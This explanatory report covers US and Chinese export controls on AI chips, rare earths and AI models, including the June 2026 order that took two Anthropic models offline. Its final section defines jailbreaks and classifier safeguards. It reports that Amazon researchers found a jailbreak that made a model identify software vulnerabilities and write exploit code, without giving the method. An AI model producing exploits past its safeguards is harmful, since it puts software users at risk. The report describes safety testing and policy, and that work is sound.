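# Export controls on advanced technology and AI models in the United States and China

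## How export controls work in the United States and China

An export control is a rule that forbids sending certain goods, software or know-how to foreigners without a government's permission, called a licence. Governments apply these rules to weapons, but the harder cases are dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools, lasers, computer chips and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) models.

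The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs US export controls on dual-use items. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs two separate control systems. Both countries moved to apply these controls to AI in 2026. In June the Commerce Department ordered the American developer Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two of its models, and in October the Chinese authorities published a draft that would control 23 AI technologies.

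### Where the controls came from and what they are for

Modern export controls grew out of the Cold War. From 1950, the United States and its allies used CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to agree on what to withhold from the Soviet bloc and China. Any exception to the embargo needed every member's consent. The members dissolved CoCom in 1994, and a looser body, the Wassenaar Arrangement, replaced it in 1996. Its 42 participating states, including Russia but not China, agree on common lists of arms and dual-use items, but each government decides for itself whether to license a given sale.

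National laws still draw on those lists. For instance, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2017 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2018), a Bureau of Industry and Security rule, incorporated the 2017 changes to the common list into American regulations. A government that wants to control something newer than the last agreed list has to act alone or persuade a few partners to join it.

Congress set out the aims of American export controls in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute behind today's dual-use controls. The first aim in its policy statement, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021), is to restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of American security. For the same reason, the chip rules in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) aim to limit China's ability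 to obtain technologies for modernising its military.

A related aim is to prevent misuse, where the worry is about particular acts more than a rival state's general strength. ECRA's list includes the spread of weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, and significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

Congress wanted export controls to preserve American military superiority, but it also reasoned that leadership in science and manufacturing depends on American firms being competitive abroad. The U.S. Code therefore requires officials to keep checking whether the controls damage the country's technological lead. It also contains a warning that controls imposed by one country alone are generally less effective when foreign suppliers offer the same items.

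ECRA does not name leverage as an aim, and refers only generally to carrying out foreign policy. China uses export controls as leverage more openly. *中国出口管制的常态化演进* (蒋, 熊 and 时, 2026), a review by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, reports that MOFCOM suspended several new controls, some of them on rare earths, until November 2026 after the two countries reached an understanding at Busan. The lawyers interpret the suspension as a change of timing, not a softening of policy. That seems right, but the controls are also bargaining chips, because MOFCOM can suspend them for a year as part of a deal.

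### The basic terms

American law defines its terms most explicitly. An *item* is a commodity, a piece of software or a technology. *Technology* means only the information necessary to develop, produce or use something, not the thing itself. It can take the form of a blueprint, a formula or a conversation, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's definitions include what a visitor could learn just by looking at a machine.

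To *export* an item is to send or take it out of the United States by any means, including email. To *reexport* it is to move it from one foreign country to another, as when a German distributor sends an American laser to Brazil. If the Brazilian buyer then passes the laser to a different user in Brazil, or uses it for a different purpose, that is an *in-country transfer*, which can also require a licence.

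An export can also happen without anything crossing a border. If an engineer from India, in California on a work visa, reads the plans for a controlled device, American law treats this as an export to India, called a *deemed export*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* limits the rule to technology and source code, the human-readable text of a program, and excludes object code, the compiled form that a computer runs. The export is treated as going to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rule doesn't apply to American citizens, green-card holders and certain protected people such as refugees. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* justifies the rule on the grounds that working in a laboratory is an effective way to get sensitive technical information.

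Storing controlled technology on a foreign server does not count as an export if the company encrypts the data from end to end to a set standard and does not deliberately choose a server in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The regulations mostly do not cover information that its owner has published for anyone to obtain and pass on freely.

A *licence* is BIS's authorisation for a particular export or other regulated activity. A *licence exception* is a standing permission in the regulations that lets an exporter proceed without applying for a licence if the transaction meets the stated conditions. ECRA defines *dual-use*, but BIS treats the term as informal shorthand because its regulations also cover purely commercial goods.

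### Three ways to need a licence

A licence requirement can arise from what the item is, from who receives it, or from what the recipient will do with it.

Tungsten-nickel-iron alloy, which is used in both counterweights and armour-piercing projectiles, illustrates control by item. According to China Briefing's *Dual-Use Items and Technology Import/Export License Management Catalogue*, a comparison of two years' Chinese lists, one entry on the 2026 list covers the alloy only if its density exceeds 17.5 grams per cubic centimetre and it also passes three thresholds for strength and stretch. Alloy that meets all four criteria needs a licence even if the buyer makes only counterweights. In the American system, the destination also matters, because most entries require a licence only for some countries.

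Some controls depend on who receives the item. An American supplier can ship a desktop printer to most of the world without a licence, but may need one if the customer is on BIS's Entity List, a register of foreign parties that the US government considers a risk.

An *end-use control* restricts an export according to what the item will be used for. A general-purpose microprocessor, for example, can run a washing machine or help to guide a cruise missile. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists cruise missiles, targeting radar and military reconnaissance drones as examples of military end uses for such chips. An exporter who knows that a shipment to certain countries is for such a use must first get a licence. Knowledge includes awareness that the use is highly probable, which officials may infer if the exporter wilfully avoids the facts.

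The triggers operate independently. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *What is the Entity List?* explains that after a customer comes off the list, an exporter still has to check the item's classification and destination, and still needs a licence if the item is going into a nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons programme.

### The American system, from statute to letter

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) directs the Secretary of Commerce to keep a list of controlled items and a list of threatening foreign persons and end uses, and to require licences. The controls apply whatever the commercial form of a transfer, including sales, joint ventures and transfers between two branches of one company. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) describes ECRA alongside other American statutes, notably the Arms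 Export Control Act, under which the State Department licenses weapons exports.

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which contain the detailed rules. The EAR cover nearly everything physically in the United States, nearly everything of American origin wherever it is, and some foreign-made goods. A foreign-made item is covered if controlled American content exceeds 25 percent of its value for most destinations, or 10 percent for a handful of embargoed ones. For some sensitive items, any amount of such content is enough. Under the foreign direct product rule, the EAR also cover items produced by specified American technology or software, or by a plant built on it. This is how BIS can regulate a chip that a Taiwanese factory ships to China.

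Not everything subject to the EAR needs a licence. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Prohibitions*, a person may go ahead without permission unless the regulations require it.

Most such requirements are based on the Commerce Control List. It has ten categories, numbered from 0 (nuclear materials) to 9 (aerospace), and each contains the same five groups: equipment (A), test and production equipment (B), materials (C), software (D) and technology (E). Every entry has an Export Control Classification Number. In 4E091, which was still the number for AI model weights in the EAR text of August 2026, the 4 stands for computers, the E stands for technology, and 091 falls in the band that BIS uses for national-security controls. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are labelled EAR99, and most can be exported without a licence.

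After classifying the item, the exporter consults a chart of countries against reasons for control. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* works through an imaginary item worth $10,000 on its way to Chad:

1. The entry gives two reasons for control that apply to this item, national security and anti-terrorism.
2. The chart has an X for Chad in the relevant national-security column and none in the anti-terrorism column. One X is enough, so the exporter needs a licence or an exception.
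3. The exception for low-value shipments stops at $5,000 for this entry. Another exception may still apply, and the exporter has to check its conditions.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also maintains the Entity List, to which it may add foreign companies, institutions or addresses that it reasonably believes are involved in activities contrary to American security or foreign policy, or pose a significant risk of becoming so. A committee from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and where appropriate the Treasury, generally makes these decisions. Each entry states which items need a licence and how officials will review applications. Licence exceptions are mostly unavailable, and a listed party may ask in writing to be removed.

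These procedures are slow and public. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can act faster by sending a company an *is-informed letter*. Many sections of the EAR let BIS inform an exporter that it now needs a licence, "either individually by specific notice or through amendment to the EAR" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022). The letter binds the company that receives it. BIS can also use a letter to require an exporter to get a licence before supplying a particular foreign customer, whether or not that customer is on the Entity List. For some foreign-made items, BIS can first give notice by phone, as long as a signed letter follows within two working days.

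Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the requirement takes effect immediately, with no public comment period, and that BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. He thinks the June order to Anthropic probably took this form. But ECRA also requires the control system to be transparent and predictable, and a letter to one company is neither for that company's competitors and customers.

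### China's two systems

The United States mostly handles export controls in one set of regulations, while China divides them by legal purpose. China's Export Control Law of 2020 governs items that bear on national security, through a list of dual-use items. An older system under the Foreign Trade Law governs technology as a matter of general trade policy, through the technology export catalogue. The table is based on *輸出禁止・輸出制限技術目録の改正* (2025), a guide that JETRO, Japan's trade-promotion organisation, commissioned from a law firm.

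| | Dual-use list | Technology export catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export Control Law; regulations on dual-use items | Foreign Trade Law; regulations on technology import and export |
| Purpose | National security and interests; non-proliferation duties | Wide: environment, domestic shortages, protection of industry, balance of payments and more |
| Coverage | Listed items, plus temporary controls on unlisted ones | Technologies only, as either prohibited or restricted |
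| What counts as an export | Moving an item out of China; also supply by a Chinese person or body to a foreign one | Transferring technology from inside China to abroad through trade, investment or cooperation, including patents, know-how and technical services |
| Who decides | MOFCOM, on applications lodged with provincial offices | Provincial commerce and science authorities |

Under China's dual-use rules, a Chinese engineer who gives dual-use know-how to a foreign colleague in Shanghai may have exported it, much as under the American deemed-export rule. The definition for China's technology export catalogue instead requires a transfer from inside China to outside.

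An exporter first checks the dual-use list. If the technology is on it, the exporter needs a dual-use licence and can ignore the catalogue. Otherwise, the exporter checks the catalogue, which lists technologies that cannot be exported and restricted technologies that need a licence. A technology on neither list can be exported freely, although the parties must still register the contract. The regulations on technology trade leave nuclear, military and similar technologies to separate rules, and the notices that accompany the catalogue do the same for dual-use technology. JETRO concludes that no technology should need both a dual-use licence and a licence under the catalogue.

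Know-how for making indium phosphide, a semiconductor material, has its own dual-use entry. Know-how for making certain lithium iron phosphate battery materials does not appear to have one, but MOFCOM and the science ministry added it to the catalogue as a restricted technology in July 2025. The boundary between the two is less principled than the table suggests, because MOFCOM justified the battery entry partly by the growing use of such materials in "sensitive" fields, which seems more like a security reason than a trade one.

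The dual-use system also has all three triggers. For items, control depends on technical composition and performance, and an exporter can no longer rely on a customs code that the list does not mention. 蒋 and colleagues describe a trading company that declared 6.6 tonnes of goods simply as magnets. Customs officers found that the goods fell under a control on samarium and fined the company 425,000 yuan, even though it had since obtained a licence for the same kind of goods. For recipients, MOFCOM keeps a control list of foreign entities, which it first used in January 2025 against 28 American entities. For end uses, MOFCOM banned all dual-use exports to Japan's military in January 2026, and all those for any other use that would strengthen Japan's military power.

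Far more information is public about the enforcement of dual-use controls than about that of the technology export catalogue. 蒋 and colleagues found 238 published penalty decisions mentioning dual-use items in 2025, up from 99 in 2024. This is a keyword count, so it is only a rough measure of enforcement. JETRO reports that the authorities publish neither licence applications nor penalties under the catalogue, so predictions about how officials would apply it to AI have to rest on its wording.

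### Model weights, API access and open-weight models

Both countries developed their export controls around machines, materials and documents. Foreigners can gain access to an AI model in several ways, and some fit these categories better than others.

*Model weights* are the numbers, often billions of them, that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without further help from its developer. Rozenshtein thinks weights fit American export controls most clearly, because they are the technology itself.

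*API access* means using a model over the internet through an application programming interface (API). The user sends a request and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. The provider can therefore refuse a customer or withdraw the model at any time. An export control on the weights alone would not affect ordinary users, because they never receive them.

An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download. Its developer cannot recall the copies or choose who runs them, so a licence requirement can only restrict access before the developer publishes the weights.

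## Controls on physical goods and computing power

Advanced AI chips are easier to control than model weights. Anyone who has the weights can copy them in minutes, but only a few factories in the world can make the chips, which then have to be physically delivered to the buyer. The United States restricts exports of the chips that Chinese AI developers want. Mineral production is also concentrated, and China restricts exports of minerals that American manufacturers need. China mines most of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals that includes the ingredients of the strongest magnets, and refines more than 90 percent of the supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

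### What American companies may sell to China

In October 2022 BIS began requiring licences for the most powerful AI chips bound for China. Under the first rule, a chip needed a licence only if it had a computing-power score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The speed of data exchange matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once.

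BIS now calls its measure of computing power total processing performance (TPP). It is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip typically does 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so its TPP is about the same either way. The Nvidia H100, for example, is rated at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800.

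Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, responded with the A800 and H800, which had nearly the same computing power as its restricted chips but slower connections. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes how BIS closed this gap in October 2023. BIS kept the licence requirement for all of China but dropped the test for connection speed, so a TPP of 4,800 was now enough by itself to require a licence. It also covered chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if they packed enough computing power into each square millimetre, to stop manufacturers from avoiding the rule by selling several small chips in place of one large one.

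Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,370. In April 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told the company that it needed a licence to sell even the H20. That summer the administration agreed to allow sales and asked for 15 percent of the revenue in return.

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that companies could sell Nvidia's H200 and a comparable AMD chip to China if they paid the government a 25 percent fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but the same computing power, so its total processing performance (TPP) is more than three times the 2023 threshold and more than six times that of the H20.

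BIS carried out the policy through a rule in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January. Exporters still need a licence, but officials now decide case by case, where before they presumed that they would refuse. This applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The applicant has to certify, among other things, that:

- American customers will not wait longer for their own orders, and the exports will not take factory capacity away from them;
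- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of its shipments to end users in the United States;
- the customer will screen its own users, including those who connect remotely;
- an independent American laboratory will test samples from each shipment in the United States before export.

If Nvidia ships 400,000 H200s to American end users, for example, it can send at most 200,000 to China. That preserves an American lead in the number of these chips but doesn't set a fixed limit on China's supply.

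The more lenient review covers only exports from the United States to customers in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants to own the same chips in a data centre in Malaysia, officials still apply a presumption of denial. This is odd as a security measure, because American officials could probably inspect a site in Malaysia more easily than one in China. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) finds that the government had mainly used export controls for national security, but from 2025 increasingly used them as a tool of foreign policy. The 25 percent fee seems to fit that description.

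### Chips made outside the United States

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes most of them. BIS controls those that meet the performance thresholds through the foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign goods made with specified American technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses equipment that depends on such technology, so in practice a chip's performance usually determines whether the rule applies. BIS expanded the rule in December 2024. *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (Cleary Gottlieb, 2025) covers this change and several other measures.

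American controls can apply to a Chinese chip that never leaves China. In May 2025, BIS warned companies that using certain Ascend chips from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei risked violating these controls, with penalties that include imprisonment, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. BIS reasoned that Huawei probably obtained the chips through unlicensed use of American technology, so anyone who uses them may be dealing in illegally exported goods.

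Factories abroad also have to work out what they are making, because a customer can send in a design without saying that the chip is for training AI. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), therefore requires chip factories and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip. They can overcome the presumption in certain ways, for instance if BIS has approved the designer. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a further rule in November 2026 removed some of those ways, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. A Chinese company would now find it harder to order chips from Taiwan through a design office in, say, Singapore.

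In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to regulate access to chips worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, proposed to sort countries into three tiers with different levels of access. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded most of it in November 2026 and removed the classification for AI model weights at the same time. It kept a licence exception for the manufacture of advanced computing items, and the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips still applies to shipments to every country.

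### Renting chips abroad

For years, Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could generally rent them. For example, a data centre in Malaysia would buy the chips, and engineers in Beijing would use them over the internet. The chips stayed in Malaysia, and the customer received only the results of the computation. BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

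BIS restricted this practice with an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. An interim final rule applies at once but stays open to public comment, in this case until 19 January 2027. A BIS press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. The title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with it in such documents.

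The rule itself, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), leaves the old advice about computing services partly intact. It regulates the chips according to their intended use, so it is an end-use control. An exporter needs a licence if all of the following are true:

1. The shipment contains advanced AI chips, computers that contain such chips, or related software or technology.
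2. The chips are for use in a data centre, anywhere in the world.
3. The data centre will provide computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company with its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or with an ultimate parent company there.
4. The computing power exceeds 12,000,000 TPP.
5. The exporter knows all this, or is aware that it is highly probable.

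Officials review applications case by case. The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show online shoppers and social media users, because BIS does not consider them the same kind of security threat.

A data centre would reach the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP with about 760 H100s, which have a TPP of about 15,800 each. It would need about 333 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each.

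The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as the H100. With 760 H800s, the training would have taken about five months. A Chinese company can therefore still rent a useful amount of computing power without a licence, but probably far too little to train a model that competes with the best of 2026.

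The threshold applies to a single data centre or to *linked data centres*, which Morrison Foerster defines as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing the chips between connected buildings. A customer might still rent 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips need to exchange data constantly, but much better for running a finished model, because each site can hold its own copy and serve its own users. The law firm expects companies to comment on how BIS adds up computing power across sites, which seems to be one of the rule's weaker points.

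The requirement also applies when the use of the chips changes. For example, a Japanese data centre might buy 2,000 H100s to serve local banks and, two years later, want to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. Those 1,000 chips have a combined TPP of 15.8 million, so the data centre would need an American licence, even if it had no part in the original export. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not remove the requirement, because the usual allowance for foreign goods with a small share of American content does not apply here.

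Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which is vague. Operators have some reason to complain, because BIS had twice advised that providing computing capacity was outside its regulations. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable.

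BIS describes the new control on renting chips as a logical extension of existing ones, because Chinese companies already needed a licence to own these chips abroad. But a data centre operator can see who its customers are and cut one off, whereas a chip is hard to recover once it is sold. That may be why officials review rentals case by case but presume denial when a Chinese company wants to own the chips in the same country.

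### The five additional countries

The November rule also requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

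This requirement depends on the destination, so it applies even if no Chinese company will use the chips. It does not apply if the chips are going to a company that is headquartered in the United States or has an American ultimate parent, and the exporter files certain reports. A supplier therefore needs a licence to ship chips to a Malaysian company's data centre in Johor, but not to an American cloud company's data centre there if it files the reports.

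The American company still has to comply with the rule on remote use, so its supplier needs a licence if the company plans to rent 1,000 H100s in Johor to a Chinese developer. The exclusion gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage in the five countries, though BIS can argue that they are easier to supervise than their local competitors.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions, a worse status in the American export control system, and temporary export bans on the foreign companies involved.

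### Megaspeed and the scale of smuggling

These controls depend on knowing who is behind a customer. The most prominent test case is Megaspeed, a data-centre company. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) describes it as a fast-growing start-up with headquarters in Singapore. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone on to China.

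American officials confirmed in November 2026 that they were investigating Megaspeed. The affair has divided the Trump administration, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation and that American authorities say Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

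Prosecutors have since charged the head of a Chinese electronics company that works with Megaspeed. CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026) reports that the indictment alleges a conspiracy to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*, which appears to describe the same case, puts the number of servers at 917. Malaysia and Singapore have stepped up their own investigations, and Megaspeed has announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips.

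The $12 billion is the reported value of all the deals, so it is a poor measure of how much anyone smuggled. The indictment is narrower, and prosecutors have yet to prove it. If each of the 917 servers held eight chips, a common design, the case would involve about 7,300 chips. If those chips were H100s, they would have almost ten times the computing power that a data centre can now rent to a Chinese company without a licence.

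Sending restricted chips on to China without a licence would have violated controls that date from 2022, but renting them to Chinese companies from a data centre in Southeast Asia was generally thought to be lawful before the November rule. An audit that finds every chip in place would be evidence against smuggling, but it would not show who had been using the chips.

Estimates of the total are much less certain. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The estimate relies heavily on press reports and other indirect evidence, and its range is so wide that the median is best read as a rough guide to scale. If the median is about right, the alleged 917 servers would amount to roughly 5 percent of one year's smuggling.

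### China's controls on minerals and know-how

MOFCOM built up China's mineral controls in stages. In December 2024 it banned exports of dual-use items to American military users and for American military purposes. The same notice generally prohibited exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, which the chip and weapons industries use, and imposed stricter checks on graphite. In April 2025 MOFCOM began requiring a licence for each export of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers need for high-performance magnets in electric vehicles, wind turbines and missiles.

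MOFCOM announced the broadest measures on 9 October 2025. It extended controls to five more rare earths, processing equipment, and lithium battery and graphite materials, and issued two notices that covered much more than specific minerals.

MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) covered goods that foreign companies make outside China. A foreign exporter would need Chinese approval for certain products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the product's value. The rare earths could be in magnets or in sputtering targets, the materials from which chipmakers deposit thin metal films. The notice also covered listed goods that foreign companies made with Chinese rare-earth technology.

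MOFCOM's Notice 62, *商务部公告2025第62号 公布对稀土相关技术实施出口管制的决定* (2025), requires a licence to export technology for mining, separating, smelting or recycling rare earths, or for making magnets from them. The requirement also covers the knowledge needed to assemble, adjust, repair and upgrade the production lines. Technology includes drawings, process parameters and simulation data.

Notice 62, like China's dual-use rules generally, treats giving know-how to a foreigner as an export, whether inside or outside China. This includes know-how shared through teaching, joint research, consulting, exhibitions and employment. A Chinese metallurgist who takes a job at a magnet factory in Australia could need a licence to use controlled knowledge at work. A separate clause bars Chinese citizens and organisations from giving substantial help to foreign rare-earth projects without permission, even if they transfer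 no controlled technology.

For transfers to a foreigner inside China, the applicant has to tell MOFCOM the recipient's current nationality, any place where the recipient has lived for more than three years, and any past or present connection with military institutions. If the recipient travels to a third country while the licence is valid, the applicant has to apply again. The notice exempts basic research and knowledge already in the public domain, but forbids publishing controlled know-how without permission.

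After the Busan understanding, MOFCOM suspended the October measures, effective 7 November 2025. Jones Day's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule* (2025) lists notices 55 to 58, 61 and 62 among the suspended measures, with 10 November 2026 as the original end date. MOFCOM also suspended the ban on gallium and the other metals until 27 November 2026. However, Pillsbury's *China Suspends Export Controls* notes that MOFCOM left the military ban in force and announced no change to the April 2025 licences.

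The controls did not resume on those dates. On 9 November 2026, MOFCOM extended the first suspension by two months without further explanation, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Two weeks later it did the same for the metals, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports. The position in early December 2026 was as follows.

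| Chinese measure | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024, first clause | Dual-use exports to the American military | In force |
| December 2024, second clause | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States, with stricter checks on graphite | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| April 2025 | Seven rare earths | In force |
| October 2025, notices 55 to 58 | Five more rare earths, processing equipment, battery and graphite materials, some industrial diamonds | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
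| October 2025, notice 61 | Foreign-made goods with Chinese rare earths or technology | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| October 2025, notice 62 | Rare-earth know-how | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, told Global Times that the latest extension showed goodwill and flexibility. Global Rift describes the extension of the October measures as a reminder that China can restore them at any time. Both could be true, but a two-month pause is less useful to manufacturers than a one-year pause because a company can hardly find a new magnet supplier in two months.

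MOFCOM also continued to impose controls on particular companies during the truce. In June 2026 it said it would deny export permits for dual-use items, including rare earths and related magnets, to 10 American companies, as Sadden (2026) reports.

### Comparing the claims over foreign-made goods

Both governments claim authority over trade between two other countries. Suppose a German company sells a $10,000 instrument to a customer in Brazil. American rules ordinarily apply on the basis of content only if the instrument contains more than $2,500 worth of controlled American content. Under notice 61, Chinese rules would have applied if the instrument was on MOFCOM's list and contained at least $10 worth of Chinese rare earths.

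The Chinese threshold is far lower, but the American rules are not always narrower. For advanced chips, the foreign direct product rule can apply even when there are no American parts, because it depends on how the factory made the chip. Notice 61 similarly covered goods made with Chinese rare-earth technology. Since October 2022, American citizens and residents have also needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips in China, a restriction similar to China's ban on helping foreign rare-earth projects.

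The two sets of rules differ most in how much they have been used. American controls on foreign-made chips have been in force for four years. The part of notice 61 on foreign-made goods was due to start on 1 December 2025, but MOFCOM suspended it in November, so it has never applied to a shipment. It would probably be hard to enforce. A laboratory can measure a chip's performance, but rare earths from China look much like those from elsewhere once they are in a magnet, so officials would have to rely on suppliers' paperwork. Both governments rely on the threat of cutting off companies that disobey. This works for the United States because chip factories need American equipment, and it could work for China because magnet users have few other suppliers.

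Both governments also tied export restrictions to corporate ownership. BIS's Affiliates Rule would extend Entity List restrictions to foreign companies in which listed parties own at least 50 percent. Jones Day notes that China's notice 61 contained a rule with a similar effect. BIS has suspended its rule until 10 January 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026), and China's suspension of notice 61 ends on the same date.

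## The June 2026 order that took two AI models offline

BIS wrote most of its chip controls as public regulations that bind every exporter. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted two AI models by sending a letter to the company that had released them three days earlier.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which trusted organisations use such models to find and repair software weaknesses.

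Fable's safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block it if it looks dangerous. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be unlikely to reach anything dangerous. Anthropic had said at launch that it expected people to find some *jailbreaks*, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block. It distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour.

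### Tensions before the release

Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance.

Anthropic and the administration also quarrelled over who could use an earlier version of Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that Anthropic gave it to 12 American launch partners in April and then to about 40 more American companies. The administration later approved a list of 111 further organisations, many of them abroad, but Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. The additions reportedly included a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency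 export controls even before Fable came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite.

Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration first threatened Anthropic with export controls over this customer, around the beginning of June. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had cut the customer off without any such threat.

### From the Amazon report to the shutdown

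Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak while testing Fable, and Amazon told Anthropic about it first. The researchers had gotten the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy also stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other developers.

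The next day the administration contacted Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded that they fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models within 90 minutes. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm in Washington, and by 10 pm Anthropic had taken both models offline. Its other models stayed available.

News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's main requirement. Anthropic had to apply for an individual licence before exporting, reexporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement included deemed exports, so it also covered foreigners inside the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, said the requirement would last until further notice, and did not explain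 why it was necessary.

The order was an is-informed letter, as Rozenshtein had expected. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick relied partly on a regulation about military-intelligence uses in specific countries, including Russia and China, even though his order covered foreigners of every nationality. Lawyers also disagree about whether using a model over the internet is an export.

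### Why a rule about foreigners became a shutdown for everyone

To obey the letter without shutting the models down, Anthropic would have needed to know each user's location and nationality. Suppose a Canadian student in Boston asks Fable for help with an essay. On the government's theory, the answer involves a deemed export to Canada. Blocking all connections from abroad would not have prevented this, because the student is already in the United States.

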